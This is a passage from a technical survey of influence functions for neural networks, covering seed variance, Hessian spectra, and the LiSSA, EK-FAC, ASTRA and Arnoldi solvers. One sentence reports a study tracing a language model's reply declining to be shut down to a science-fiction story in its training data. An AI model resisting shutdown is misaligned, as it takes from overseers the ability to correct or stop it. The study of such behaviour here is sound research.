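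Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on the Concrete dataset. The correlation between the predictions of unrolling and those of influence functions rose to about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. The gradient of the measured output had only a tiny component in directions of zero curvature, so the part that the theorem leaves open hardly affected the predictions. The experiment compares the two estimates only with each other, not with the results of retraining.

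### Random seeds and a single retraining

Each random seed produces a different model from the same dataset, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing one model from a distribution. With their approach, distributional training data attribution, they aim to predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

A re-examination of leave-one-out retraining on Concrete found that the correlation between the outputs predicted by unrolling and the actual outputs was close to zero when individual runs were compared. When both were averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. The original and retrained models used independently chosen seeds, so the result did not depend on matching runs. Removing one example had a predictable effect, but it was tiny compared with the variation between seeds.

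The squared error of a prediction, averaged over seeds, splits into two parts, as Ilyas and Engstrom set out:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across seeds

No method that predicts the average outcome can reduce the variation caused by the random seed. Suppose the average effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 1, and changing the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect prediction of the average effects would have an expected correlation of about 0.10 with the results of one retraining per example. Averaging the results over 100 seeds would raise the correlation to about 0.71, and 500 seeds would raise it to about 0.91.

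With 50 removals, as in the ImageNet test, a correlation of 0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over 20 networks, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard did, may not be enough either.

Averaging over seeds or fixing the seed makes the test fairer. Averaging measures what a training procedure tends to produce without the example, while fixing the seed, as in the tests of MAGIC, measures what one particular run would have produced without it. A method that predicts single runs perfectly would also give the average if applied to enough seeds, but one that predicts the average perfectly need not predict any single run.

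Averaging over seeds can also hide an example's main effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between seeds. When they ranked random subsets of the Concrete data by the effect of removing them, only 8% of the top tenth by change in mean were also in the top tenth by change in variance. In their tests on Concrete and MNIST, every method except unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance poorly.

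## Measured eigenvalues and the steps they require, from ResNet-18 to Mistral 7B

The eigenvalues in the four-parameter example were invented, but trained networks have the same mixture on a far larger scale, with a few large eigenvalues, an enormous number near zero and some negative ones. Two measurements of such a spectrum are enough to calculate how many steps LiSSA needs. When λ is small, it needs far more steps than most users run.

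### Spectra of image classifiers

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian for small networks, some with about 5,000 parameters. After training, almost all the eigenvalues were close to zero and a handful were much larger. When they trained ReLU networks to sort points into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of clusters. Widening a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images left the large eigenvalues almost unchanged and added small ones.

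The Gauss-Newton matrix G explains much of this pattern. If a network has a single output, each training example adds curvature to G in only one direction, so with 5,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, at least 4,000 eigenvalues of G are zero. If the examples fall into a few tight classes, the directions within each class nearly coincide, which leaves roughly one large eigenvalue per class. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) found the same division in modern image classifiers, with the large eigenvalues coming from G and most of the spread around zero coming from R, the curvature of the network itself.

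Sagun and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, but these were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, however, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that the negative eigenvalues of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet had almost the same total size as the positive ones at the end of training (0.434 against 0.449 on their scale). They suspect the earlier result reflects small datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. This makes sense, because R shrinks as the network's errors shrink, and a ResNet-18 still makes many errors on ImageNet.

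### Estimating a spectrum without forming the matrix

Ghorbani and colleagues could not compute the eigenvalues of networks with more than ten million parameters directly. They used stochastic Lanczos quadrature, an older method that needs only Hessian-vector products:

1. Pick a random vector.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian, and remove from the result any component along the earlier vectors. Repeat with the new vector, for m products in total.
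3. Write down how the Hessian acts within the space of these vectors, which gives an m × m matrix.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of this small matrix. Each one stands for a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and its eigenvector gives the group's estimated share of the spectrum.

In the four-parameter example, the eigenvalues were 100, 1, 0.01 and −0.005. Starting from (1, 1, 1, 1), two products give the values 99.99, with a share of 25%, and 0.33, which represents the other three eigenvalues. With three products, a single value of 0.0024 represents the two flattest directions, whose eigenvalues are 0.01 and −0.005, so none of the computed values is negative. A fourth product separates these two eigenvalues.

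Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 products per random vector and found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. They blurred each eigenvalue with a Gaussian of standard deviation about 0.003, so their plots cannot distinguish 0.001 from zero or from −0.001. With damping of λ = 0.002, however, those eigenvalues would give components of 333, 500 and 1,000. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) also warns that the method resolves the cluster near zero with only finite precision.

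### Language models have a long tail

The most detailed measurement so far comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a language model with about 150 million parameters and ran 1,200 products, each over 10 million tokens. Rounding errors spoiled the calculation after about 100 products unless every earlier vector was kept. Storing those vectors took 750 gigabytes of memory spread over 16 GPUs. By their rule of thumb, m products can resolve eigenvalues down to the largest divided by m², so 1,200 products can resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

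In the models trained with small and medium batches, the number of large eigenvalues was close to the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. Below them was a long tail, in which the i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/i for G and to 1/i^0.65 for the Hessian. The tail has no gap separating the directions that matter from those that don't, so the spectrum has no natural cutoff to use as λ. Dividing λ by ten puts about ten times as many eigenvalues of G above it.

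The models also had negative Hessian eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues rescaled the parameters by Adam's step sizes and found that the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones in the model trained with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. Making this rescaled Hessian positive definite would require a λ at least as large as its largest positive eigenvalue. Damping would then weaken every direction by at least half, which is a strong reason to use G instead.

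Measurements of much larger models are coarse. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but could not go beyond about ten Hessian-vector products, because rounding errors produced spurious copies of eigenvalues. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) also used ten products on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They found very large negative eigenvalues but describe their plot of the spectrum as only indicative, because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model. Under Meterez and colleagues' rule, ten products cannot resolve eigenvalues smaller than 1% of the largest.

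Granziol and Juarev approximated each Hessian-vector product by moving the parameters a short distance ε in both directions and subtracting the two gradients. On a model with 160 million parameters, they saw distinct large eigenvalues when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and at 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

### Three settings from two numbers

Klochkov and Liu turned their convergence conditions for LiSSA into rules for its three settings. The rules do not require the whole spectrum, only the largest eigenvalue of G, h_max, and its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues:

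| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Step size α | 1/(h_max + λ) |
| Batch size | At least 2 × trace / h_max |
| Number of steps | 2/(αλ), which equals 2(h_max + λ)/λ |

The factor of 2 in the batch rule is a safety margin. For language models, batch size is measured in tokens. Klochkov and Liu chose the factor of 2 in the number of steps for illustration. In a direction with no curvature, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ, so about e⁻², or 14%, of the error remains after 2/(αλ) steps. Reducing it to 1% would take 2.3 times as many steps.

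### Why an unbiased recursion can still diverge

LiSSA is right on average, but individual runs can diverge, as in the earlier one-parameter example. A simplified version of Klochkov and Liu's counter-example, with 100 parameters, shows the role of the trace. Each training example has an input x with 100 random entries of 1 or −1, and contributes the matrix xxᵀ. This matrix has one eigenvalue of 100, in the direction of x, and 99 eigenvalues of zero. The average over all examples is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1.

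A step size of 1 therefore brings the average error to zero in one step. But with a batch of one, the step multiplies the part of the error along x by 1 − 100 = −99. Ignoring the noise that sampling adds at every step, the average squared error grows 99-fold each time, and averaging ten runs divides it by only ten.

A batch of B examples multiplies the average squared error by 99/B instead. The trace is 100 and the largest eigenvalue is 1, so the rule gives a batch size of 200, which roughly halves the squared error at each step.

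A smaller step size also works. Zhu and Cangelosi apply the step-size limit to each batch's own matrix, which here requires a step size of 0.01 for a batch of one. Again ignoring sampling noise, reducing the error to 1% then takes about 920 steps, compared with 14 for batches of 200 and a step size of 1. The batches of one use fewer examples in total, about 920 instead of 2,800, but the steps must run one after another.

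*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) illustrates why small batches need smaller steps. As the sample it used to estimate a Hessian shrank from 1% to 0.01% of the training data, the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues both grew. Estimates from larger samples are more stable, and Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

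A run that breaks the batch rule can still converge, because a few extreme runs can dominate the average squared error. Meterez and colleagues give an example where each step multiplies the error by either 0 or −2, with equal probability. The average squared error doubles at every step, but almost every run soon draws a 0, and its error stays at zero from then on.

Klochkov and Liu tested the effect of batch size on a ResNet-18, for which their rule gives a recommended batch size of about 100 images. They ran LiSSA for 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10, and averaged ten runs for the smallest batch. The scores settled faster with batches of 100 or 200 than with batches of 10, even after averaging.

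### How many steps real models need

To apply the rules, Klochkov and Liu measured G on ImageNet for two image classifiers and on web text for three open language models. They estimated the trace from products with random vectors, and the largest eigenvalue by using random projections to compress G into a much smaller matrix. The last column of the table applies their formula to λ = 0.01:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue of G | Published batch size | Published steps, λ = 5 | Steps for λ = 0.01 |
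|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 100 | 150 | 54,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 470 | 5 | 200 | 94,000 |
| OPT 1.3B | 780 | 30 | 500 | 156,000 |
| Llama-1 7B | 1,600 | 50 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 5,600 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,120,000 |

The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 does not follow from the rule, which gives about 90. For language models, the batch requirement is easy to meet because a single sequence usually contains more than 200 tokens.

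The published step counts are modest because they are calculated for λ = 5. Koh and Liang used λ = 0.01, and Bae and colleagues mostly used 0.001. If each step on Mistral 7B took one second, a single test example would take about half an hour with 2,000 steps and 13 days with 1,120,000. The standard bound for conjugate gradients gives only about 2,000 steps at λ = 0.01, but each step would have to use the whole training set or a large fixed sample of it.

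Klochkov and Liu acknowledge that LiSSA is feasible on large models only with sufficiently large damping. Damping of λ = 5 is strong compared with the eigenvalues for Mistral 7B, which average about 0.00008 and sum to a trace of about 573,000. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, at most 573,000/5, or about 115,000, of them can exceed 5. In the remaining directions, at least 99.998% of the total, the damped inverse divides the gradient by a number between 5 and 10. The estimate in these directions is therefore within a factor of two of a plain gradient product, apart from a constant factor.

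Even λ = 0.01 is larger than at least 99% of Mistral's eigenvalues, but it would let the curvature affect many more directions, up to 57 million by the same calculation. That would not necessarily improve the estimate. In one test by Wang, Deng and colleagues (*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, 2025), raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence estimates computed with conjugate gradients. They also found that the best settings differed between datasets and models.

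Some users combine a small λ with very few steps. *FT-NCFM* (2025), a method for condensing the training data of robot-control models, uses λ = 0.01 and about 50 LiSSA steps with batches of 32. The paper justifies stopping there on the grounds that further steps brought diminishing returns. But LiSSA also progresses slowly in flat directions when it is still far from the solution. By the earlier rule of 1/(αJ), stopping after 50 steps adds damping of at least a fiftieth of the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is above 0.5, the added damping exceeds the stated 0.01.

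### Checks against the PBRF

Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA with the PBRF on both ResNets, using λ = 5. They picked 25 training images and 500 test images at random from ImageNet. For each training image, they solved one system with LiSSA, calculated the image's influence on all 500 test images, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning the network on the PBRF objective. The fine-tuning used the same batch size, step size and number of steps as LiSSA.

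For some training images, the LiSSA and PBRF results agreed closely. For others, both were almost indistinguishable from zero. For the rest, both were large but did not match. Klochkov and Liu do not report how often each outcome occurred or give an overall correlation, so the test shows that LiSSA can match the PBRF at these settings but not how reliably it does so.

They suggest that the mismatches arose because fine-tuning moved the network too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. This is surprising because they gave the training image a weight of only 10⁻⁸. With λ = 5, the linearised objective moves the parameters by at most two billionths of the gradient's length. Another possible explanation is that both calculations had begun to diverge, since they used the same batch size and step size.

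LiSSA overflowed on ResNet-50 for one training image. Klochkov and Liu attribute this to an unusually large gradient. But LiSSA is linear in the gradient, so doubling the gradient only doubles the result, and divergence could explain this failure as well.

### What the inverse changes in a language model

With λ = 5, the damped inverse leaves most directions nearly unchanged but shrinks the steepest ones, in Mistral 7B by a factor of more than 1,000 relative to the flat ones. Klochkov and Liu tested whether this makes a visible difference in OPT 1.3B. They used ten sentences stating historical or scientific facts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and a paraphrase of each. They measured the similarity of every pair of sentences by the cosine of the angle between their gradients and by an equivalent score that includes the damped inverse.

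When Klochkov and Liu compared plain gradients, unrelated sentences generally looked more alike. With the inverse Hessian applied, a sentence and its paraphrase were consistently more similar than unrelated sentences. Their explanation is that the steep directions are common to many training gradients and may represent general features such as sentence structure, while the flatter directions may carry more specific content. Shrinking the steep directions would then give the specific content more weight.

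They can prove a version of this for a bag-of-words model, which predicts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. As λ approaches zero, the influence between two documents is, up to a constant, the sum over all words of

(frequency in document 1) × (frequency in document 2) / p

where p is the word's overall probability. This resembles TF-IDF, a standard method in text search that gives more weight to rare words. A shared word with a probability of 0.0001 counts a hundred times as much as one with a probability of 0.01, if both are equally frequent in the two documents. Damping changes the weight from 1/p to approximately 1/(p + λ), so with λ = 0.001 the rare word counts only ten times as much.

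The sentence experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because it covers only 20 sentences, all written by a language model, and measures similarity of meaning, not the effect of removing training text. The stated step size of 0.003 is also too large for OPT 1.3B. With a largest eigenvalue of 780, each step would multiply the error in the steepest direction by about −1.4, so LiSSA would diverge. Either the step size or the measured eigenvalue must be wrong for this run.

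## EK-FAC preconditioning and the directions of low curvature

LiSSA converges slowly in directions of low curvature, so it often takes thousands of steps, and far more when damping is weak. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids iteration by replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix G with an approximation that can be inverted directly. The same approximation can also precondition an iterative solver, which then needs only a few hundred steps.

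### From one layer's gradient to two small matrices

A fully connected layer with M inputs and P outputs has an input vector a, with a 1 appended if the layer has biases. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the gradient with respect to the weights is the outer product daᵀ, so the entry for the weight from input j to output i is dᵢaⱼ.

To estimate G, the program draws each label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities and computes d for that label. Averaging the products of the resulting weight gradients gives the Fisher information matrix, which equals G for the usual losses. The layer's block of G contains the average of dᵢaⱼdₖaₗ for every pair of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries.

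K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed for training networks, replaces the average of a product by a product of averages:

average of dᵢdₖaⱼaₗ ≈ (average of dᵢdₖ) × (average of aⱼaₗ)

The averages on the right form two small matrices, S of size P × P and A of size M × M, each with a million entries here. The approximate block is their Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every product of an entry of A and an entry of S. The Kronecker product of any eigenvector of A with any eigenvector of S is an eigenvector of the block, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues.

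George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, kept these eigenvectors but measured the eigenvalues again. The corrected eigenvalue for an eigenvector q of A and an eigenvector w of S is

average of (wᵀd)² (aᵀq)²

which is the actual curvature of G in that direction.

A last layer with two inputs and one output shows why the correction matters. Suppose the output gives the probability of one of two classes through a logistic function. For 60% of the examples the input is (1, 0) and the probability is 0.5, and for the other 40% the input is (0, 1) and the probability is 0.99. The average of d² is 0.25 for the uncertain examples and 0.0099 for the confident ones. The last two columns show the damped inverse for λ = 0.001:

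| | Curvature, weight 1 | Curvature, weight 2 | Inverse, weight 1 | Inverse, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact G | 0.15 | 0.0040 | 6.6 | 202 |
| K-FAC | 0.092 | 0.062 | 10.7 | 16 |
| EK-FAC | 0.15 | 0.0040 | 6.6 | 202 |

K-FAC misses most of the eigenvalue spread because only the confident examples use the second weight. EK-FAC is exact here because its eigenvectors happen to match those of G.

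If EK-FAC's eigenvectors do not match the block's, each corrected eigenvalue is a weighted average of the block's true ones, so EK-FAC overestimates the curvature in the flattest directions. Suppose a layer has true eigenvalues of 100 and 0, and EK-FAC's eigenvectors are off by a hundredth of a radian. The corrected eigenvalues are 99.99 and 0.01. With λ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 1 along the flat direction, the exact solution has length 100, while EK-FAC's has length about 50.

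### Applying the damped inverse

EK-FAC solves (G + λI)s = v one layer at a time:

1. Arrange the layer's part of v as a P × M matrix.
2. Rotate the matrix into the eigenvectors of S and A.
3. Divide each entry by its corrected eigenvalue plus λ.
4. Rotate back.

Damping is simple in EK-FAC because it only adds λ to each eigenvalue. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (Grosse and Martens, 2016) explains that adding λI in K-FAC breaks the Kronecker structure, so users often add about √λ to each factor instead. If both factors have an eigenvalue of 1 and λ = 0.01, the product becomes 1.21 when it should be 1.01.

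Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, but this is done only once per model. Each later solve takes on the order of M²P + MP² operations, whatever the value of λ. The main burden is memory, since for a transformer layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up more than five times as much memory as the weights.

### What EK-FAC assumes

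EK-FAC treats different layers as uncorrelated, which sets the curvature between them to zero. It also takes its eigenvectors from K-FAC, which treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. Most implementations draw only one random label per example, which adds sampling error. Hong and colleagues have since measured the error from each of the main approximations separately.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in an image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each position. Grosse and Martens make two further assumptions to keep the Kronecker form:

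- Spatial homogeneity: the average inputs are the same everywhere, and correlations depend only on the distance and direction between two positions.
- Spatially uncorrelated derivatives: the output gradients at different positions are uncorrelated.

They consider homogeneity fairly harmless because convolution treats all positions alike. The assumption about derivatives looks stronger, but they found it described their networks quite well. In their example, the second convolutional layer of AlexNet has 128 output channels, with 1,201 weights and biases for each, so its full block has about 24 billion entries. The two factors that replace it have about 1.5 million between them.

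In a transformer, the gradient is a sum over the tokens of a sequence. The curvature of a 512-token sequence would be 512 times that of one token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and 512² times if they were identical. The true factor varies between directions, so *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* computes the eigenvectors as if tokens were independent and then measures the eigenvalues with the full summed gradients.

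Some users replace the random labels with the real ones, which gives the "empirical" Fisher matrix. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, does this and argues that it makes no material difference because only the ranking of the scores is used. But the choice can change the ranking. In the logistic example, suppose that every confident example has the label the network predicts. The average of d² for those examples is then 0.0001 instead of 0.0099, and the damped inverse for the second weight rises from 202 to about 960, while the inverse for the first weight stays at 6.6.

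### Influence functions for large language models

In their 2023 study of language models, Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models no larger than vision transformers with 300 million. The study included only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which make up most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention weights as fixed.

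They set each layer's λ to a tenth of its average eigenvalue. In Mistral 7B, where the eigenvalues average about 0.00008, that rule would give a typical λ of about 0.000008, roughly 600,000 times smaller than Klochkov and Liu's λ = 5. LiSSA would then need about 1.4 billion steps by Klochkov and Liu's formula. EK-FAC makes such weak damping computationally feasible, but it does not make the flattest directions of its approximation more accurate.

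Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than plain gradient products. EK-FAC was also far faster with several queries, because LiSSA must solve a new linear system for each one. The results on small networks are better evidence, because the researchers could optimise the PBRF accurately there. For the language model, they could only approximate it with many Adam steps.

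Once the inverse was no longer a bottleneck, most of the computation went into the gradients of candidate training sequences. Grosse and colleagues reduced this by storing each layer's part of the solved query vectors as a rank-32 matrix, so that hundreds of queries fit in memory and could share one pass over the data. They searched at least 10 million sequences for most queries. For a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down, the most influential sequence for the largest model came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer is about to lose its crew. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences only shared words with the reply.

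EK-FAC is still in common use. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) applies it to the MLP layers of language models using the Kronfluence package, and *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends it to models trained in several stages.

### ASTRA

More computation does not make EK-FAC's answer more accurate, because the error comes from its assumptions. LiSSA has no such limit but converges slowly. Wang and colleagues combined the two in a solver called ASTRA. Write Ĝ for the EK-FAC matrix and Gₖ for an estimate of G from a random batch. ASTRA repeats

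uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − α (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ ((Gₖ + λI) uₖ − v)

Without the factor (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹, this iteration is LiSSA. The program computes the bracket with one Hessian-vector product and then multiplies by the EK-FAC inverse as before. If the iteration starts from zero with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, so ASTRA starts from that answer.

Apart from sampling noise, the updates stop only when the bracket is zero, so u then solves the system with the true G. Errors in Ĝ therefore affect the speed of convergence but not the final answer. The speed depends on the eigenvalues of (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹(G + λI), which would all be 1 if Ĝ were exact.

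In the example with the tilted eigenvectors, G + λI has eigenvalues of 100.01 and 0.01, so LiSSA would need about 46,000 steps to reduce the error to 1%. After preconditioning, the eigenvalues are 1.71 and 0.29. The correct value is 100, and EK-FAC gives 50. Starting from there, ASTRA with the full G and α = 1 reaches 75 after two steps, 87.5 after four and 99.2 after twelve. A preconditioner can therefore remove nearly all the eigenvalue spread even when its own estimate of the largest component is off by half.

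Random batches prevent such large steps in practice. Klochkov and Liu's rule sets the batch size at twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. Preconditioning shrinks the largest eigenvalue, but every direction with curvature above λ then adds at least a half to the trace. If there are thousands of such directions, the rule may require thousands of examples per batch. Smaller steps can make up for smaller batches, which is probably why Wang and colleagues used values of α around 0.01 or lower.

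### Tests against retraining

Wang and colleagues measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on about 100 queries per dataset. They retrained each network on 100 random halves of the training data, with 10 to 100 random seeds for each half:

| Data | Network | Training examples | Networks retrained | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Fully connected | 896 | 10,000 | 0.0017 |
| Parkinsons | Fully connected | 5,280 | 10,000 | 0.00091 |
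| MNIST | Fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.0052 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.0052 |
| FashionMNIST, 30% random labels | Fully connected, 3 epochs | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 4,656 | 1,000 | 0.011 |

They took λ from SOURCE's formula, 1/(ηK), and used the same value for EK-FAC and ASTRA, so differences in damping cannot explain the results.

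ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, both for influence functions and inside SOURCE. With one trained model, its influence estimates scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, the only convolutional network, where the averaged estimates scored 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. The extra assumptions EK-FAC makes for convolutions may explain this gap, but one network is not enough to confirm it.

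Averaging over models generally helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. Averaging reduces errors that differ between training runs, but not those that EK-FAC's assumptions cause in every run. On FashionMNIST, much of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging, so the randomness of training had probably hidden it.

ASTRA was also easier to tune. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 1 down to 0.00001, in factors of ten, on four of the datasets. The best value for ASTRA was 0.01 on all four. For the solver without preconditioning, the best value was 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and Concrete, and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. That solver's LDS was very sensitive to the choice of α.

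ASTRA usually levelled off within 200 steps, while the unpreconditioned solver progressed slowly. But a solver can level off before it has solved the system exactly. With α = 0.01, 200 steps leave 13% of the starting error in any direction where the preconditioned curvature is 1. The values of α listed for the main comparison are even smaller. On MNIST, α starts at 0.00052 and halves every 50 steps, and momentum multiplies its effect by about ten. Taken literally, these settings remove only about 40% of the error in such a direction. The higher scores may therefore come from a partial correction of EK-FAC.

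### How much the flat directions contribute

Stopping LiSSA early acts as extra damping, which mainly affects the flat directions. To test whether this harms influence estimates, Wang and colleagues reran both solvers on MNIST and FashionMNIST with λ = 0.0001, low enough for small curvatures to matter. They used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to define five nested subspaces, containing the directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 respectively. As each solver ran, they projected its current solution onto each subspace and computed the LDS from that projection alone.

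The solvers converged first in the steepest directions. Restricting the solution to these directions gave a clearly lower LDS than including flatter ones, and the gap widened as the solvers ran. The LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, so the later improvement came from the flat ones. ASTRA also converged more slowly in flat directions, but the delay was much shorter than without preconditioning.

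The comparison was fair to the unpreconditioned solver, because Wang and colleagues chose the step size that gave it the highest LDS in the widest subspace. But the test covers only two small fully connected networks and one arbitrary query for each. EK-FAC's flat directions may also contain small parts of steep ones, as in the tilted example, so the split by curvature is approximate. The experiment also leaves out directions with eigenvalues below 0.00001, which may be the majority in a large language model.

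### Arnoldi iteration drops the flat directions

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the calculation by discarding flat directions. The method uses Arnoldi iteration, which works like the Lanczos procedure for estimating a spectrum, with about 200 Hessian-vector products. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, typically between 10 and 100 of them, and reduces every gradient to its components along these eigenvectors. To score a pair of examples, it multiplies their matching components, divides each product by the corresponding eigenvalue and adds up the results.

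The Hessian-vector products are needed only once per model. A program can also compute the few components of each gradient without storing the full gradient. On a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters, scoring with 100 eigenvectors took under two seconds, compared with 4,900 seconds for ten steps of LiSSA per example. The one-off stage took 15 hours for a vision transformer with 300 million parameters. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) builds on the same low-rank approximation to group a model's errors.

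However, dropping the flat directions can remove most of the estimate. In the four-parameter example, keeping only the two largest eigenvalues gives a score of 1.01. Damping with λ = 0.1 gives 20.5, of which 19.6 comes from the directions that Arnoldi would drop. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so the method keeps the terms with the least weight in the formula.

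Schioppa and colleagues defend this choice partly by proving that leaving out directions with curvature of at most h changes the quadratic that the solver minimises by at most ½h times the squared length of the parameter change. But a small eigenvalue does not guarantee a small error, because the parameter change is longest in flat directions. If a direction has curvature h = 0.01 and a gradient component of 1, the change has length 100 and the bound is 50. With the same gradient component, a direction with curvature 100 contributes only 0.005 to the quadratic.

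They also show, more persuasively, that when the Hessian is estimated from a sample of the data, the variance of the solution in a direction with curvature h grows as 1/h². An error of 0.001 in the curvature changes the solution's component in that direction by 0.1% when h = 1, but by about 10% when h = 0.01.

Schioppa and colleagues also tested the Arnoldi method by randomly relabeling a fifth of a set of MNIST images and ranking all the images by their influence on their own loss. On a network small enough for an exact inverse, Arnoldi with enough eigenvectors found the wrong labels better than the exact Hessian did. They attribute this to near-zero eigenvalues that distort the exact inverse. Keeping the smallest eigenvalues instead of the largest worked less well. Damping would also limit the distortion, without discarding the directions with near-zero eigenvalues.

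Results on larger models were mixed. On the 800,000-parameter network, random projections that ignored curvature did slightly better than Arnoldi, with an AUC of 98.6% against 98.2% at 100 dimensions. On a translation model, Arnoldi with 20 dimensions found corrupted sentence pairs with an AUC of 93.8%, against 85.2% for the same number of random projections. Even a few high-curvature directions can therefore be useful for some tasks.

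These findings appear to conflict with the subspace experiment, in which restricting the solution to steep directions lowered the LDS, but the tasks and the matrices differ. The steepest directions of an image classifier largely correspond to its classes, so an image with the wrong class label probably has a large gradient in those directions. Predicting how a network changes when a random half of its training data is removed also depends on finer differences between examples. In addition, the flat part of an undamped Hessian includes negative and near-zero eigenvalues, while ASTRA uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

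The choice of method also depends on how many queries and training examples a user has:

| Method | For each new query | For each training example | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | A few matrix multiplications per layer | A full gradient | Kept, but often too steep |
| ASTRA | A few hundred Hessian-vector products on batches | A full gradient | Kept, and corrected step by step |
| Arnoldi | 10 to 100 gradient components | 10 to 100 gradient components | Dropped |

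Arnoldi suits jobs such as cleaning a very large dataset. Schioppa and colleagues scored 2.2 million sentence pairs an hour with ten eigenvectors, and a translation model trained on the lowest-scoring tenth of the data did far better than one trained on all of it. If the same data is searched for only a few queries, ASTRA's extra steps add little time, because computing the training gradients takes much longer than solving for each query. With thousands of queries and a small training set, those steps could take up most of the time, and EK-FAC without them may be the only practical way to keep the flat directions.

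## Whether a more exact inverse gives better estimates

ASTRA's higher scores suggest that inverting the Gauss-Newton matrix G more exactly improves influence estimates. But G only approximates the Hessian, and the formula's assumptions fail in networks that are not fully trained, so a more exact inverse won't necessarily give estimates that match retraining better. Hong and colleagues tested this by starting from the exact Hessian and adding the usual approximations one at a time.

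### Four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC

They used the dataset of 1,797 digit images and trained tanh networks with SGD, in batches of 32 and without weight decay. The main network had eight layers of 16 units, and they stopped it after 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs. They also varied the depth and width at 100 epochs. For each setting they compared the estimates with about 5,000 retrained networks. Each step towards K-FAC discards some information:

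1. **Hessian to G.** This drops the curvature of the network itself.
2. **G to its diagonal blocks.** This drops the curvature between layers, which depends on whether changes in two layers affect the outputs in similar ways.
3. **Blocks to EK-FAC.** EK-FAC ignores any interaction between K-FAC's directions.
4. **EK-FAC to K-FAC.** This loses the link between a layer's inputs and its output gradients on the same example.

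In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the exact Hessian usually had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) at least as high as G's, and scores then fell from G to the diagonal blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. The differences shrank as training continued and grew with depth. Deeper networks also had lower scores with every matrix.

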